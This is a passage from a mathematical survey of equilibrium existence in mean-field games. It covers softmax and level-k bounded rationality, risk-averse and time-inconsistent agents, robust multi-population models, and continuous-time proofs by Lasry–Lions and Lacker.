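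Eich and colleagues also show that the first notion is a first-order approximation of the third. For a softmax policy with temperature $\alpha$ and entropy $H(\pi)$, the soft value of a state is $\langle\pi,Q\rangle+\alpha H(\pi)$. A first-order expansion of the log-sum-exp replaces the entropy with its maximum, $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of actions. Since $\alpha\log n$ is the same in every state, it doesn't affect choices, and dropping it leaves the recursion for $Q^\pi$. The error at each decision is $\alpha(\log n-H(\pi))$, which tends to zero at low temperatures and also at high ones, where the policy is nearly uniform.

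At infinite temperature, all three notions give the uniform policy. Eich and colleagues describe them as equivalent at zero temperature too, since each approaches perfectly rational play. But when there are several rational equilibria, the notions can lead to different ones. In the two-room example, the soft-value agent still favours the right room as $\alpha\to0$, while the other two agents choose each room with equal probability. Both rooms are worth 0, so all of these choices are optimal for a rational agent. The approximation error tends to zero, but softmax divides it by $\alpha$, so it can still affect the choice between tied options.

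### Rock-paper-scissors and an epidemic

Eich and colleagues tested the three notions in a multi-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which all agents start in a neutral state. At each step an agent picks rock, paper or scissors, and its move succeeds with probability one minus the share of the population already in that state. An agent gains in proportion to the share of the population it beats and loses in proportion to the share that beats it. The weight is 10 for paper against rock and for scissors against paper, and 1 for rock against scissors.

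If the game ended with the first rewards, rational agents would choose rock and scissors with probability 10/21 each and paper with probability 1/21, and the three noisy notions would coincide at every temperature. In the longer game, the computed first moves follow a separate curve for each notion, from the rational equilibrium at low temperatures to the uniform policy at high temperatures.

In the epidemic game, agents are healthy or infected and choose whether to quarantine. Infected agents recover with probability 0.4 per step. Healthy agents outside quarantine catch the disease with probability 0.81 times the infected share, and those in quarantine never do. Infection costs 1 per step and quarantine 0.5. (The published reward formulas also charge healthy agents in quarantine for being infected. This is probably a misprint, because at a total cost of 1.5 rational agents would never quarantine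 in this game.)

With 10% of the population infected at the start and $\alpha=1$, Eich and colleagues computed all three equilibria by averaging each new flow with earlier ones. The three calculations proceeded similarly at first, then converged to different policies. None of these policies had zero exploitability, as expected when agents make mistakes.

Repeating the response without averaging also converged for the epidemic and for randomly generated games with 100 states and 10 actions. It did not converge in rock-paper-scissors at $\alpha=1$, although equilibria of all three kinds exist there. Averaging the flows produced convergence in that game but slowed it in the others.

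### Planning a few steps ahead

Eich and colleagues' other kind of bounded rationality is a short planning horizon. At time $t$, agents count only the rewards up to $H$ steps ahead. They find an equilibrium of the game restricted to that window, carry out its first step, and then do the same for the window that starts one step later. A receding-horizon equilibrium is a chain of such fixed points. If $m_t$ is the population's distribution at time $t$, and $\Phi^t$ and $\Psi^t_{m_t}$ are the response and population maps for the window starting there, the chain satisfies

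$$\pi^{(t)}\in\Phi^t\big(\Psi^t_{m_t}(\pi^{(t)})\big),\qquad m_{t+1}(x')=\sum_x m_t(x)\sum_a\pi^{(t)}_t(a\mid x)\,p(x'\mid x,a,m_t).$$

Each window is an ordinary finite mean-field game. If rewards and transitions are continuous, it has an equilibrium from any starting distribution, by Kakutani's theorem for rational agents and Brouwer's for noisy ones. The chain starts with an equilibrium of the first window, whose first step gives $m_1$. An equilibrium of the next window, starting from $m_1$, then gives $m_2$, and so on. Later windows never affect earlier ones, so a window's equilibrium doesn't have to change continuously with $m_t$. If a window has several equilibria, the population's later path can depend on which one is chosen.

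A stationary version would be harder to obtain because $m_t$ would have to reproduce itself, so the starting distribution would depend on the window equilibrium it gives rise to. The set of window equilibria has a closed graph as a function of the starting distribution, but it need not be convex, so Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply directly. If every window had exactly one equilibrium, it would vary continuously with the starting distribution, and Brouwer's theorem would be enough.

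Short-sightedness can add or remove equilibria. In the left-right game, the crowding penalty comes at time 1, so an agent who looks only at the current reward sees no difference between left and right at time 0. Any split of the population, including everyone going left, is then an equilibrium for otherwise rational agents. Short-sighted softmax agents always split evenly, even in the coordination version, so at $\alpha=0.1$ that version loses the two lopsided equilibria it has with full foresight.

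The agents' forecasts beyond the next step are often wrong because the agents expect others to follow plans that everyone will revise. Eich and colleagues measure exploitability by summing what an agent could gain within each window. This sum can be zero even when an agent with full foresight would deviate. For example, if all the short-sighted agents in the left-right game go left, none sees a reason to change, but an agent who looked one step further could avoid a penalty of 1.

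As the planning horizon $H$ grows, receding-horizon equilibria approach those of the full game. Eich and colleagues found that longer horizons gave policies closer to the full-horizon one in a randomly generated game. Solving the windows one after another is slow. For rock-paper-scissors with ten steps and $H=5$, each of six windows needed about 1,000 iterations. Solving all six at once, and updating each window's starting distribution as the earlier windows changed, took little more than 1,000 iterations in total.

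### Level-k and ε-greedy agents

Level-k reasoning avoids the fixed point altogether. The economist Rosemarie Nagel used it in 1995 to explain how people play guessing games. Level-0 agents follow some simple given policy $\pi^0$, such as choosing at random. Level-1 agents respond to a population of level-0 agents, level-2 agents respond to a population of level-1 agents, and so on:

$$\pi^k\in\Phi(\Psi(\pi^{k-1})).$$

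The recursion stops after $k$ steps, so it needs only a best response at each step and a rule for breaking ties. It does not require continuity or convexity. Cognitive hierarchy models, in which agents respond to a mixture of all lower levels, work the same way.

The level-k model gives a prediction even for the threshold game without an equilibrium, where going left pays off only if at most half the population does so. If level-0 agents split evenly, level-1 agents all go left and level-2 agents all go right. If the population is 20% level 0, 50% level 1 and 30% level 2, then 60% of it goes left, and the level-1 agents get −1 instead of the 1 they expected. The model allows this because it doesn't require beliefs to match behaviour.

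An ε-greedy agent picks a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise chooses uniformly at random, where $\varepsilon$ is now a fixed number between 0 and 1. This rule is common in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't smooth the response. In the left-right game with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the probability of going left jumps from 0.95 to 0.05 as the share on the left passes one half. The agent in effect makes no payoff error with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a huge one otherwise, so the errors have no density and the response can still jump when actions tie.

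An equilibrium exists by Kakutani's theorem if agents may break ties in any way. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent who allows for its own future random actions behaves like a perfectly rational agent in a game where each chosen action has probability $\varepsilon$ of being replaced by a random one. The new rewards and transitions are averages of the old ones, so they are continuous whenever the old ones are, and the proof for rational agents applies unchanged. Cui and Koeppl's theorem also applies, so the composed map can't be a contraction unless it is constant.

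The probability that an ε-greedy agent makes a mistake doesn't depend on how much payoff the mistake loses. In the mean-field prisoner's dilemma with $\varepsilon=0.1$, 5% of the population cooperates however large the advantage of defecting. Under softmax, that share shrinks as the advantage grows, which is closer to how people judged the two lights.

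## Risk-averse and time-inconsistent agents

The existence proofs for finite games assume that each agent maximises a sum of expected rewards. This sum is linear in the occupation measure, so the set of best responses is convex. Using a sum also lets an agent plan backward from the last step, because a decision that is best when its time comes is also best as part of the original plan. If agents are risk-averse or their preferences change as time passes, the set of best responses may not be convex and backward planning may fail.

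Suppose the population starts from one of two equally likely distributions, and the agent can't find out which. At time 0 the agent loses 1 under the first distribution and nothing under the second, whatever it does. At time 1, action A earns 1 under the first distribution and action B earns 1 under the second. If the agent picks A with probability $y$, its expected total is $y-1$ under the first distribution and $1-y$ under the second.

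These average to zero for every $y$, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. A risk-averse agent at time 0 wants $y=1$, which gives 0 in both cases. At time 1, however, the loss is in the past and the remaining rewards are $y$ and $1-y$, so the safest choice is $y=\tfrac12$, and the agent no longer wants to carry out the plan it made at time 0. The objective also isn't linear, because a linear objective always has a deterministic optimum and at time 1 only an even mix is best.

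One can define such an agent's response as the policy it would commit to at time 0, or as the policy that results when it chooses again at each step, taking its later behaviour as given.

### Risk over starting distributions

*Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* lets the agent choose again. The population starts from one of $K$ distributions, the $k$-th with probability $w_k$, and a single policy has to work for all of them. In the paper's motivating example, a health report wrongly lists the number of infected people as zero, so nobody goes into quarantine.

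Let $V$ be an uncertain payoff that equals $V_k$ under the $k$-th starting distribution. A convex risk measure $\rho$ assigns a number to each such payoff and has three properties:

- if $V_k\le V'_k$ for every $k$, then $\rho(V)\ge\rho(V')$;
- adding a certain amount $m$ to the payoff lowers the risk by $m$;
- $\rho(\theta V+(1-\theta)V')\le\theta\rho(V)+(1-\theta)\rho(V')$ for $0<\theta<1$, so diversifying never makes risk worse than average.

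By a theorem that Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied published in 2002, these are exactly the functions of the form

$$\rho(V)=\max_q\Big\{-\sum_k q_kV_k-D(q)\Big\},$$

where $q$ ranges over probability distributions on the $K$ cases and $D$ is a penalty function. It is as if an adversary chose the probabilities to hurt the agent, subject to the penalty. The paper sets $D$ to $1/\tau$ times the relative entropy of $q$ from $w$. The calculation that produced the softmax policy then gives

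$$\rho(V)=\frac1\tau\log\sum_k w_k\,e^{-\tau V_k},\qquad q_k\propto w_k\,e^{-\tau V_k}.$$

As $\tau\to0$, the risk tends to minus the expected payoff, and as $\tau\to\infty$, to minus the worst payoff. For example, suppose the population is disease-free with probability 0.99 and infected with probability 0.01, and a policy earns 0 in the first case and −10 in the second. The expected loss is 0.1, but at $\tau=1$ the risk is about 5.4, because the adversary puts more than 99% of the probability on the infected case.

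In state $x$ at time $t$, the agent minimises the stage cost

$$c_t(x)=\frac1\tau\log\sum_k w_k\exp\Big(-\tau\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid x)\,Q^\pi_{k,t}(x,a)\Big)+\alpha\,\Omega(\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)).$$

Here $Q^\pi_{k,t}$ are the policy's own action values against the $k$-th flow, excluding penalties. In a mean-field risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, the policy minimises this cost in every state at every time, given its later decisions and the $K$ flows it produces. With a single starting distribution and negative entropy, this equilibrium is the quantal response equilibrium based on the policy's own values $Q^\pi$.

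The formula uses the same weights $w_k$ in every state, so an agent that falls ill doesn't update them, even though its illness is evidence that the population started out infected. The agent is also risk-averse only about the starting distribution, because $Q^\pi_{k,t}$ averages over the agent's own random outcomes.

### Existence with and without a regulariser

The paper's existence proof works backward from the last step. A fixed policy $\pi$ produces one flow from each starting distribution. At the last step, the action values are just the rewards, so they don't depend on any later decision. The risk term is convex in the action probabilities and the regulariser is strictly convex, so the cost has exactly one minimiser in each state. These minimisers determine the values $V_{k,T-1}$ and therefore the action values one step earlier. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives a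 single response to $\pi$.

The rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz in the population's distribution, so the cost is continuous in the flows and the policy. The same argument as for perfectly rational agents then shows that the response map has a closed graph, and the paper applies Kakutani's theorem.

Existence does not require the regulariser. For a policy $\pi$, let $B(\pi)$ be the set of policies that minimise the cost in each state at each time when later decisions follow $\pi$ and the flows are those of $\pi$. Each cost is a convex function of the probabilities chosen at that point, so its minimisers form a convex set, and $B(\pi)$ is a product of such sets. $B$ has a closed graph by Berge's theorem, so Kakutani's theorem gives a policy with $\pi\in B(\pi)$. Under this policy, each decision is optimal given the later ones. The argument works for every convex risk measure,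 because all such measures are continuous when there are finitely many outcomes.

This argument requires a convex risk measure. If the agent in the opening example judged its options at time 1 by the best case, it would accept $y=0$ or $y=1$ but no mixture, so the set of minimisers would not be convex.

### Tests on seven games

The paper iterates the composed map in seven games and measures how far a policy is from equilibrium by

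$$\Delta(\pi)=\max_t\,\lVert\pi_t-\Phi(\Psi(\pi))_t\rVert,$$

where $\Psi$ now gives all $K$ flows. This is a distance between policies, so unlike exploitability it doesn't measure how much an agent could gain. The table gives $\Delta$ for entropy-regularised policies that assume a single starting distribution and for risk-neutral policies that maximise the average reward over all of them.

| Game | $\alpha$ (entropy) | One start, entropy | Average, entropy | Average, log barrier |
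|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 5 | 0.013–0.090 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Congestion | 15 | 0.017–0.145 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Beach bar | 2 | 0.057–4.770 | 1.451 | 0.497 |
| Treasure hunting | 1.5 | 0.037 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear-quadratic | 1 | 0.307–0.334 | 0.066 | 0.013 |
| Random linear | 28 | 0.049–0.118 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The iteration brought $\Delta$ to zero in all seven games after 10 to 30 steps, with either entropy or the log barrier. The other policies solve different problems, so their positive values of $\Delta$ show only that the problems have different solutions.

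The effect on rewards was mostly small. In the epidemic game, the average reward was −22.17 for the risk-averse policy and −22.00 for the best single-start policy, with a reported uncertainty of 0.06. In the congestion game, the rewards for all the policies were between −3.295 and −3.290. The exception was the beach bar game, in which one of the five starting distributions, with probability 0.1, puts everyone in the same place. In this game, the risk-averse policy's reward was 0.065, compared with −0.052 for the risk-neutral one. But the paper evaluates every policy against the flows of the risk-averse equilibrium, which favours the policy adapted to them.

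In every run, $\tau$ equalled $1/\alpha$, up to rounding. The games with the highest temperatures therefore had the least risk aversion, so the experiments can't separate the effects of temperature and risk aversion.

The paper also reports a run of the iteration without a regulariser, but shows the outcome only as a plot. It concludes that convergence can't be guaranteed in that case, although an equilibrium still exists by the argument above.

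### Guarding against other populations

Jeloka and colleagues model several large populations, such as trading algorithms and human investors, whose rewards depend on each other's distributions. Each population has a nominal forecast of how the others' distributions will change over time, but its agents are unsure of that forecast and prepare for deviations from it.

For population $j$ and forecast $\mu$, the ambiguity set $\mathcal W_j(\mu,\varepsilon)$ contains all flows $\hat\mu$ of the other populations that meet three conditions. They start from the known initial distributions, each population could produce its flow by some policy, and

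$$\tfrac12\sum_x\big|\hat\mu^k_t(x)-\mu^k_t(x)\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every other population } k \text{ and time } t.$$

The left side is the share of population $k$ that is in a different place from the forecast. At $\varepsilon=0$ the agent trusts the forecast completely, and at $\varepsilon=1$ it prepares for anything the others could do. If $\xi_t$ is the distribution of the agent's own state under its policy, the payoff is

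$$\min_{\hat\mu\in\mathcal W_j(\mu,\varepsilon)}\ \sum_t\sum_x\xi_t(x)\,r_t(x,\mu^j_t,\hat\mu_t).$$

The agent commits to a policy at time 0 that maximises this minimum. Suppose it wants to meet a second population, which is forecast to go left, and its payoff is the share of that population on its own side. If the agent goes left with probability $y\ge\tfrac12$, the worst case is that a share $\varepsilon$ of the population goes right instead, which gives a payoff of $\varepsilon+y(1-2\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$ the best choice is $y=1$, the same as without uncertainty. For $\varepsilon>\tfrac12$ it is $y=\tfrac12$, which guarantees a payoff of $\tfrac12$. At $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ every $y$ from $\tfrac12$ to 1 is optimal.

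The existence proof uses occupation measures, which form a fixed convex set in this model. For each $\hat\mu$ the total reward is linear in the occupation measure, so its minimum over $\hat\mu$ is concave. The best responses therefore form a convex set.

The closed-graph argument requires the ambiguity set to vary continuously with the forecast. The difficult part is showing that the set can't suddenly shrink. Let $\nu$ be a flow in the set for $\mu$, and let the forecasts $\mu_n$ converge to $\mu$. If the largest distance $\Delta_n$ from $\nu$ to $\mu_n$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, then $\nu$ isn't in the set for $\mu_n$. Moving $\nu$ a fraction $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_n$ of the way towards $\mu_n$ brings it inside, and this fraction tends to zero. The mixture is still a possible flow because the set of possible flows is convex. Applying Berge's theorem to the minimum and then to the maximum gives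 the closed graph, and Kakutani's theorem then gives an equilibrium for every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1.

Adding entropy changes little in this proof. The entropy term is a continuous and concave function of the occupation measure, so the payoff remains continuous and concave.

Uncertainty about starting distributions doesn't fit into this framework, because one policy produces a different occupation measure from each start. Averaging the occupation measures of two policies weights each policy at a state by how often it visits that state. These weights differ between starts, so there may be no single policy that produces all the averages. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* therefore needs convexity only in the probabilities chosen at a single decision, whereas *Beyond Nominal Equilibria* needs it for the whole plan.

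### How much entropy makes the robust game a contraction

Jeloka and colleagues extend Cui and Koeppl's theorem to show that, without entropy regularisation, a composed map that produces only finitely many flows is either constant or not a contraction. The requirement of finitely many flows is more restrictive for risk-averse agents, because their best response can be a mixture whose probabilities vary continuously.

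With entropy, they obtain an explicit threshold at $\varepsilon=1$. The reward must be a sum of two parts, one that depends on the other populations and one that depends on the agent's own. Let $\ell_{j,t}$ be the Lipschitz constant of the second part at time $t$, with the $\ell_1$ distance between distributions. The composed map is a contraction if

$$\alpha>\max_j\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{j,t}.$$

The condition doesn't involve the other populations. An agent who prepares for everything they could do doesn't need to predict what they will do, so each population in effect plays a separate game.

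The proof shows that the entropy term is strongly concave in the occupation measure, with constant $\alpha$, by comparing the probability distributions that two policies give over whole paths through the game. The relative entropy between these distributions is at least half their squared $\ell_1$ distance, and the two policies' distributions at any single time are no further apart than their distributions over whole paths.

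In the left-right game, which has only one population, the penalty on a side changes by half the $\ell_1$ distance between two distributions, so the condition is $\alpha>\tfrac12$. This threshold is exact because the softmax response has slope $-1/(2\alpha)$ at an even split.

For $\varepsilon$ strictly between 0 and 1, the ambiguity set moves with the forecast. The theorem then also requires rewards that are linear in the other populations' distributions, and a higher temperature:

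$$\alpha>\max_j\left(L_j+2L^a_j\Lambda_{j,\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $L_j$ is the sum from the previous condition, $L^a_j$ measures how strongly the other populations affect the reward, and $\Lambda_{j,\varepsilon}$ bounds how fast the worst-case flow changes with the forecast. Since there may be several worst-case flows, the proof gives the adversary a small quadratic penalty that makes its choice unique. The bound doesn't depend on this penalty, so the proof can let the penalty go to zero.

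In their experiments, Jeloka and colleagues perturb the other populations' flows and report the average drop in reward over the worst tenth of cases. In one game, a population tries to meet another on a five-by-five grid. The ordinary equilibrium policy earns 7.67 and its reward drops by 7.65, while the risk-averse policy earns 0.35 and its reward drops by 0.29. Subtracting the drops leaves 0.02 and 0.06, so the risk-averse agent gives up almost all of its normal reward for a tiny gain in bad cases.

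In a trading game calibrated to Apple's share price, earnings in the worst tenth drop by 25.21 for the ordinary policy and 22.09 for the risk-averse one. But the ordinary policy starts from 136.65 and the risk-averse one from 130.56, so the ordinary policy still earns more in the worst tenth, about 111.4 against 108.5. The risk-averse agent guards against the worst feasible flow, so it needn't do better on a sample of perturbations.

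### Playing against one's later selves

An agent can also abandon its plans even if it isn't risk-averse. If it discounts future rewards by the same factor at every step, it ranks two future options the same way today and tomorrow. Many people discount differently and revise their plans as a reward comes closer. Following the economist Robert Strotz, one can treat such an agent as a series of selves, one for each time, who play a game against each other. Each self takes the behaviour of later selves as given, and the agent's response to a flow is an equilibrium of this game.

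For example, suppose an agent counts an immediate reward in full and every later reward at half its value. At time 0 it can leave and receive 0.6 immediately, or stay. If it stays, at time 1 it can spend, which earns 1 at once, or save, which earns 2 at time 2. At time 1 both options are worth 1, so the agent is indifferent. At time 0, however, it values spending at 0.5 and saving at 1. If the later self saves with probability $u$, staying is worth $0.5(1+u)$ at time 0, so the agent prefers to stay when $u>0.2$.

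In one equilibrium between the selves, the agent leaves at time 0 and would spend if it reached time 1. In another, it stays and then saves. If we average the two policies, the agent stays with probability ½ and, at time 1, saves with probability ½. Staying is then worth 0.75, so the agent should stay with certainty at time 0, and the average isn't an equilibrium.

The set of responses therefore contains more than one policy and is not convex, even though the population plays no role in the example. This can't happen to an agent who discounts by a constant factor, because an agent who is indifferent between actions at time 1 is then also indifferent between them when evaluating them from time 0.

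We therefore can't apply Kakutani's theorem to $\Phi\circ\Psi$, but we can apply it to the map $B$ from the risk-averse game. Under $B$, each self responds to the old policy of its later selves, so its best choices form a convex set. At a fixed point, the policy is an equilibrium between the selves and reproduces the population flow. A finite game with continuous rewards and transitions therefore has an equilibrium even when its agents are time-inconsistent.

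### Entropy in continuous time

In continuous time, an agent has a separate self at every instant, and no single self acts long enough to affect the total reward. A policy is therefore defined as an equilibrium between the selves if changing it over the next $h$ units of time gains at most an amount that shrinks faster than $h$ as $h$ goes to zero. *Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Mean Field Games* (Bayraktar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for agents who choose the drift of a randomly moving state, with rewards that depend on how long they take to arrive. It proves that an equilibrium exists by adding entropy and letting its weight go to zero.

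Let $V(t,s,x)$ be the value that the self at time $t$ assigns to being in state $x$ at a later time $s$. An ordinary agent would need only one value for each $s$ and $x$, but here the selves disagree. With entropy, the policy has the density

$$\pi_t(a\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\frac{b(t,x,\mu_t,a)\cdot\nabla_xV(t,t,x)+r(0,x,\mu_t,a)}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $b$ is the drift and $r(0,\cdot)$ the reward without delay. This is a softmax over the immediate reward plus the rate at which the action moves the state towards higher values.

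The fixed-point map takes a guess for the value function and the flow, forms the softmax policy, and returns the value function and flow that this policy produces. As with $B$, the agents respond to old guesses about their own later behaviour, so the proof does not have to describe the full set of responses to a flow.

Schauder's theorem requires a compact convex set that the map sends into itself. For the flows, bounded drift and noise keep the population from moving or spreading too fast. For the value functions, Bayraktar and colleagues show that the entropy of the policy grows at most logarithmically with the slope of the value function. If the guessed value function has norm $y$, in a norm that includes its slope, the new value function has norm at most $A(1+\log(1+y))$ for some constant $A$. A logarithm eventually grows more slowly than $y$, so if the bound is large enough, every guess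 that satisfies it gives a new value function that also satisfies it. For example, a bound of 25 works when $A=5$.

The theorem assumes that:

- drift, noise and rewards are bounded and sufficiently smooth in time and state, and drift, noise and running rewards are Lipschitz in the population's distribution;
- the noise acts in every direction and the agent can't control it;
- drift and running rewards are Lipschitz in the action;
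- the set of actions is bounded and has no infinitely thin spikes;
- the initial distribution has a finite moment of order slightly above two.

The condition on the action set ensures that enough of the set lies near every action. Although the density concentrates around the best actions as $\alpha$ falls, this keeps it from becoming too concentrated. An equilibrium exists for all $\alpha$ up to some positive $\alpha_0$. The proof needs low temperatures, whereas contraction results need high ones, so it suits a method that takes $\alpha$ to zero.

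The bounds on the value function and its slope don't depend on $\alpha$, but the bounds on its second derivatives do. In the limit, the value function therefore satisfies its equation only in a weaker sense. The policies also converge only on average over small regions of time and space, which isn't enough to show that the population's distribution converges. Bayraktar and colleagues prove separately that the population densities converge, so the limiting policy produces the limiting flow.

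The limit is an equilibrium of the original game, but it may be randomised. An earlier existence theorem for deterministic policies required the drift and rewards to separate the action from the population, and the best action to vary smoothly. Without such conditions, a deterministic equilibrium may not exist even for a single agent.

Convergence is also guaranteed only along a subsequence of temperatures, so the limit may not be unique. Even a unique limit can depend on the regulariser. In the spending and saving example, the two options tie, so an entropy-regularised agent saves with probability ½ at every temperature and, in the limit, stays at time 0. If the regulariser is instead relative entropy to a prior that puts probability 0.1 on saving, the agent saves with probability 0.1. Staying is then worth only 0.55, so in the limit the agent leaves.

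## Continuous states, actions and time

In a finite game, the set of policies is compact, and the flow, the reward and the entropy are continuous functions of the policy. When states, actions or time are continuous, compactness and continuity can both fail. For example, the distributions that place the whole population at the point $n$ on the real line, for $n = 1, 2, \dots$, have no convergent subsequence, because the population moves off to infinity.

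Existence proofs for infinite models mostly rely on weak convergence. Distributions $\mu_n$ converge weakly to $\mu$ if the average of every bounded continuous function under $\mu_n$ converges to its average under $\mu$. On a closed, bounded set of positions, every sequence of distributions has a weakly convergent subsequence. This is also true on an unbounded set if the whole sequence satisfies a bound that stops part of the population from moving off to infinity, such as a bound on the average squared distance from the origin.

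Weak convergence makes more sets compact than stronger notions of convergence do, but it makes fewer functions continuous. It can also lead to limits that are not ordinary policies. Suppose an agent starts at 0, can only move left or right at speed 1, and loses $x^2$ per unit of time at position $x$. If it repeatedly moves out to distance $h$ and back, it loses an average of $h^2/3$ per unit of time. It can make this loss as small as it likes by turning round more often, but it can't reach zero without standing still, which isn't one of its actions.

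### The coupled equations

In the standard continuous model, an agent at position $X_t$ in $d$-dimensional space chooses a velocity $a_t$ and is also pushed around by random noise:

$$dX_t=a_t\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t,$$

where $W$ is Brownian motion and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Against a flow $\mu$, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb E\left[\int_0^T\big(f(X_t,\mu_t)-L(a_t)\big)\,dt+g(X_T,\mu_T)\right].$$

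Here $f$ and $g$ are the running and final rewards, and $L$ is a convex effort cost. Let $v(t,x)$ be the most the agent can still expect to collect from position $x$ at time $t$. Moving at velocity $a$ raises this value at the rate $a\cdot\nabla v$, so the agent picks the $a$ that maximises $a\cdot\nabla v-L(a)$. The maximum is called the Hamiltonian,

$$H(p)=\max_a\{a\cdot p-L(a)\},$$

which is the convex conjugate of $L$. If $L$ is strictly convex, the best velocity is unique and equals $\nabla H(\nabla v)$, for the same reason that a regularised agent's response is the gradient of its attainable value. An equilibrium then solves

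$$-\partial_t v-\tfrac{\sigma^2}2\Delta v-H(\nabla v)=f(x,\mu_t),\qquad v(T,x)=g(x,\mu_T),$$

$$\partial_t\mu_t-\tfrac{\sigma^2}2\Delta\mu_t+\operatorname{div}\big(\mu_t\,\nabla H(\nabla v)\big)=0,\qquad \mu_0\ \text{given}.$$

The first line is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous form of the backward recursion for action values. The second is the Fokker–Planck equation, the continuous form of the population map. Many papers follow Lasry and Lions and define a mean-field game as this system.

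### The Schauder proof

Lasry and Lions proved existence with a fixed-point argument, which Pierre Cardaliaguet set out in notes on Lions's lectures at the Collège de France. The version below uses the effort cost $L(a)=\tfrac12|a|^2$, for which the best velocity is $\nabla v$. It assumes that the noise is positive, the starting distribution has a finite second moment, and $f$ and $g$ are bounded and continuous, with slopes in $x$ of at most $C$.

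The first step is to bound how fast agents move. For any fixed flow, an agent who starts at $x'$ can copy the velocities of an agent who starts at $x$. Under the same noise, the displacement between them stays $x'-x$, so their rewards differ by at most $C(1+T)|x-x'|$. The slope of $v$ is therefore at most $K=C(1+T)$, so no agent chooses a speed above $K$.

Agents then move an average distance of at most $Ks+\sigma\sqrt{ds}$ in a time $s$, and the second moment of their positions stays below a fixed number. These bounds are the same for every flow the agents might face. The flows that satisfy them form a convex set, which is compact by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem if we measure the distance between two distributions by the average distance agents would have to travel to turn one into the other.

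Schauder's theorem also requires the map from the old flow to the new one to be continuous. If the flows $\mu^n$ converge to $\mu$, the value functions $v^n$ converge to $v$. Their gradients converge too, because the noise smooths the value functions enough to rule out small but steep ripples in $v^n - v$, and so the velocities converge. The noise also ensures that each velocity field produces only one flow, so the new flows converge. The theorem then gives a flow that the map sends to itself.

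The proof becomes harder when agents react to each other's actions as well as positions. In a model of natural resource extraction, for example, each producer's profit depends on how much the others sell. The Hamiltonian then contains an average of the other agents' value gradients, so the population's positions alone aren't enough to solve the backward equation. Ambrose, Lopes Filho and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudomeasure distributions for nonseparable, nonlocal mean field games*, use a contraction argument to solve for the value gradient and the flow together. The argument works for any time horizon if the final reward or the Hamiltonian is small enough. The population can start as a finite number of point masses, as it does in a game with $N$ agents, because the noise immediately spreads them into a smooth density.

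### Randomised controls

If agents have several optimal controls, the map is set-valued and Schauder's theorem no longer applies. *Mean field games via controlled martingale problems* (Lacker, 2014) handles this case with relaxed controls. A relaxed control assigns to each time a probability distribution $\Lambda_t$ over actions, and the agent's state drifts at the average of the corresponding velocities. The agent in the example that can't stand still can now stay at 0 by giving left and right a probability of ½ each, and so attain the best possible value. When the set of actions $A$ is compact, the set of relaxed controls is compact too.

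In Lacker's proof, an agent chooses a joint distribution $P$ of its control and its path, which is the continuous-time counterpart of an occupation measure. For a fixed flow $\mu$, a distribution $P$ is admissible if the path starts from $\mu_0$ and if, for every smooth function $\varphi$ that vanishes outside a bounded set, the process

$$\varphi(X_t)-\int_0^t\int_A \mathcal L\varphi(s,X_s,\mu_s,a)\,\Lambda_s(da)\,ds$$

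is a martingale, meaning that its expected future change is always zero. Here $\mathcal L\varphi$ is the expected rate of change of $\varphi$ under action $a$. This condition is linear in $P$, and so is the expected reward. Hence the optimal $P$ form a convex set, however many optimal controls there are.

Lacker first assumes that $A$ is compact and that the drift and noise are bounded, which makes the set of admissible $P$ compact. To apply Berge's theorem, he must also show that this set varies continuously with $\mu$. Limits of admissible distributions are admissible because the martingale condition still holds in the limit. For the converse, he takes any $P$ that is admissible for $\mu$, keeps its control and noise, and recomputes the path with a nearby flow $\mu_n$ in place of $\mu$. The drift and noise are Lipschitz in the state, so the new path stays close to the old one.

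Each optimal $P$ then gives a distribution of paths, and so a new flow. This step is linear, so it preserves convexity. Lacker's map keeps the old flow $\mu$ in the transitions, as Saldi and colleagues' map does in discrete time. The old and new flows agree at a fixed point, which exists by Fan and Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem.

The equilibrium policy can be chosen to depend only on time and current position. Lacker averages the action distribution over all agents who are at the same place at the same time, which leaves the reward and the distribution of positions at each time unchanged. If $A$ is convex, the drift is linear in the action, the reward is concave in it and the noise doesn't depend on it, agents can also replace the random action with its mean. The drift stays the same and the reward doesn't fall, so there is an equilibrium without randomisation. This fails for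 the agent who can't stand still, because its set of actions, $\{-1,1\}$, doesn't contain the mean, 0.

Noise also allows some discontinuous rewards. If the noise acts in every direction and agents can't control it, Lacker doesn't require the drift and running reward to be continuous in the agent's own position. Both can also depend on the agent's rank, meaning the share of the population below the agent. Rank can change abruptly when many agents occupy the same point and all move slightly, but with this noise the population has a density at every time after the start, so no point holds a positive share of it.

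### When effort is too cheap

To allow unbounded actions, Lacker cuts the game off at larger and larger bounds, finds an equilibrium for each bound and takes a limit. The danger is that agents exert more and more effort as the bound rises and the population escapes to infinity. Lacker assumes that the effort cost grows like $|a|^{p'}$, while rewards grow at most like the $p$-th power of distance, with $p'>p$. In equilibrium an agent must do at least as well as it would with some fixed action. Working out both sides gives

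$$\mathbb E\int_0^T\!\!\int_A|a|^{p'}\Lambda_t(da)\,dt\;\le\;C\left(1+\mathbb E\int_0^T\!\!\int_A|a|^{p}\,\Lambda_t(da)\,dt\right),$$

with the same constant $C$ for every cut-off. Since $p'>p$, the left side would outgrow the right if effort became very large. Effort therefore stays bounded, and the equilibria have a convergent subsequence.

If $p'=p$, there may be no equilibrium. In Lacker's counterexample, with the time horizon set to 1, agents on the real line pay $a^2$ per unit of time for velocity $a$ and a final penalty of $(X_1-2m)^2$, where $m$ is the average final position of the population. Everyone wants to end up twice as far out as the average. Suppose the average starting position is $m_0\ne0$. The best compromise between effort and penalty takes an agent, on average, halfway from its start to $2m$, so the actual average is

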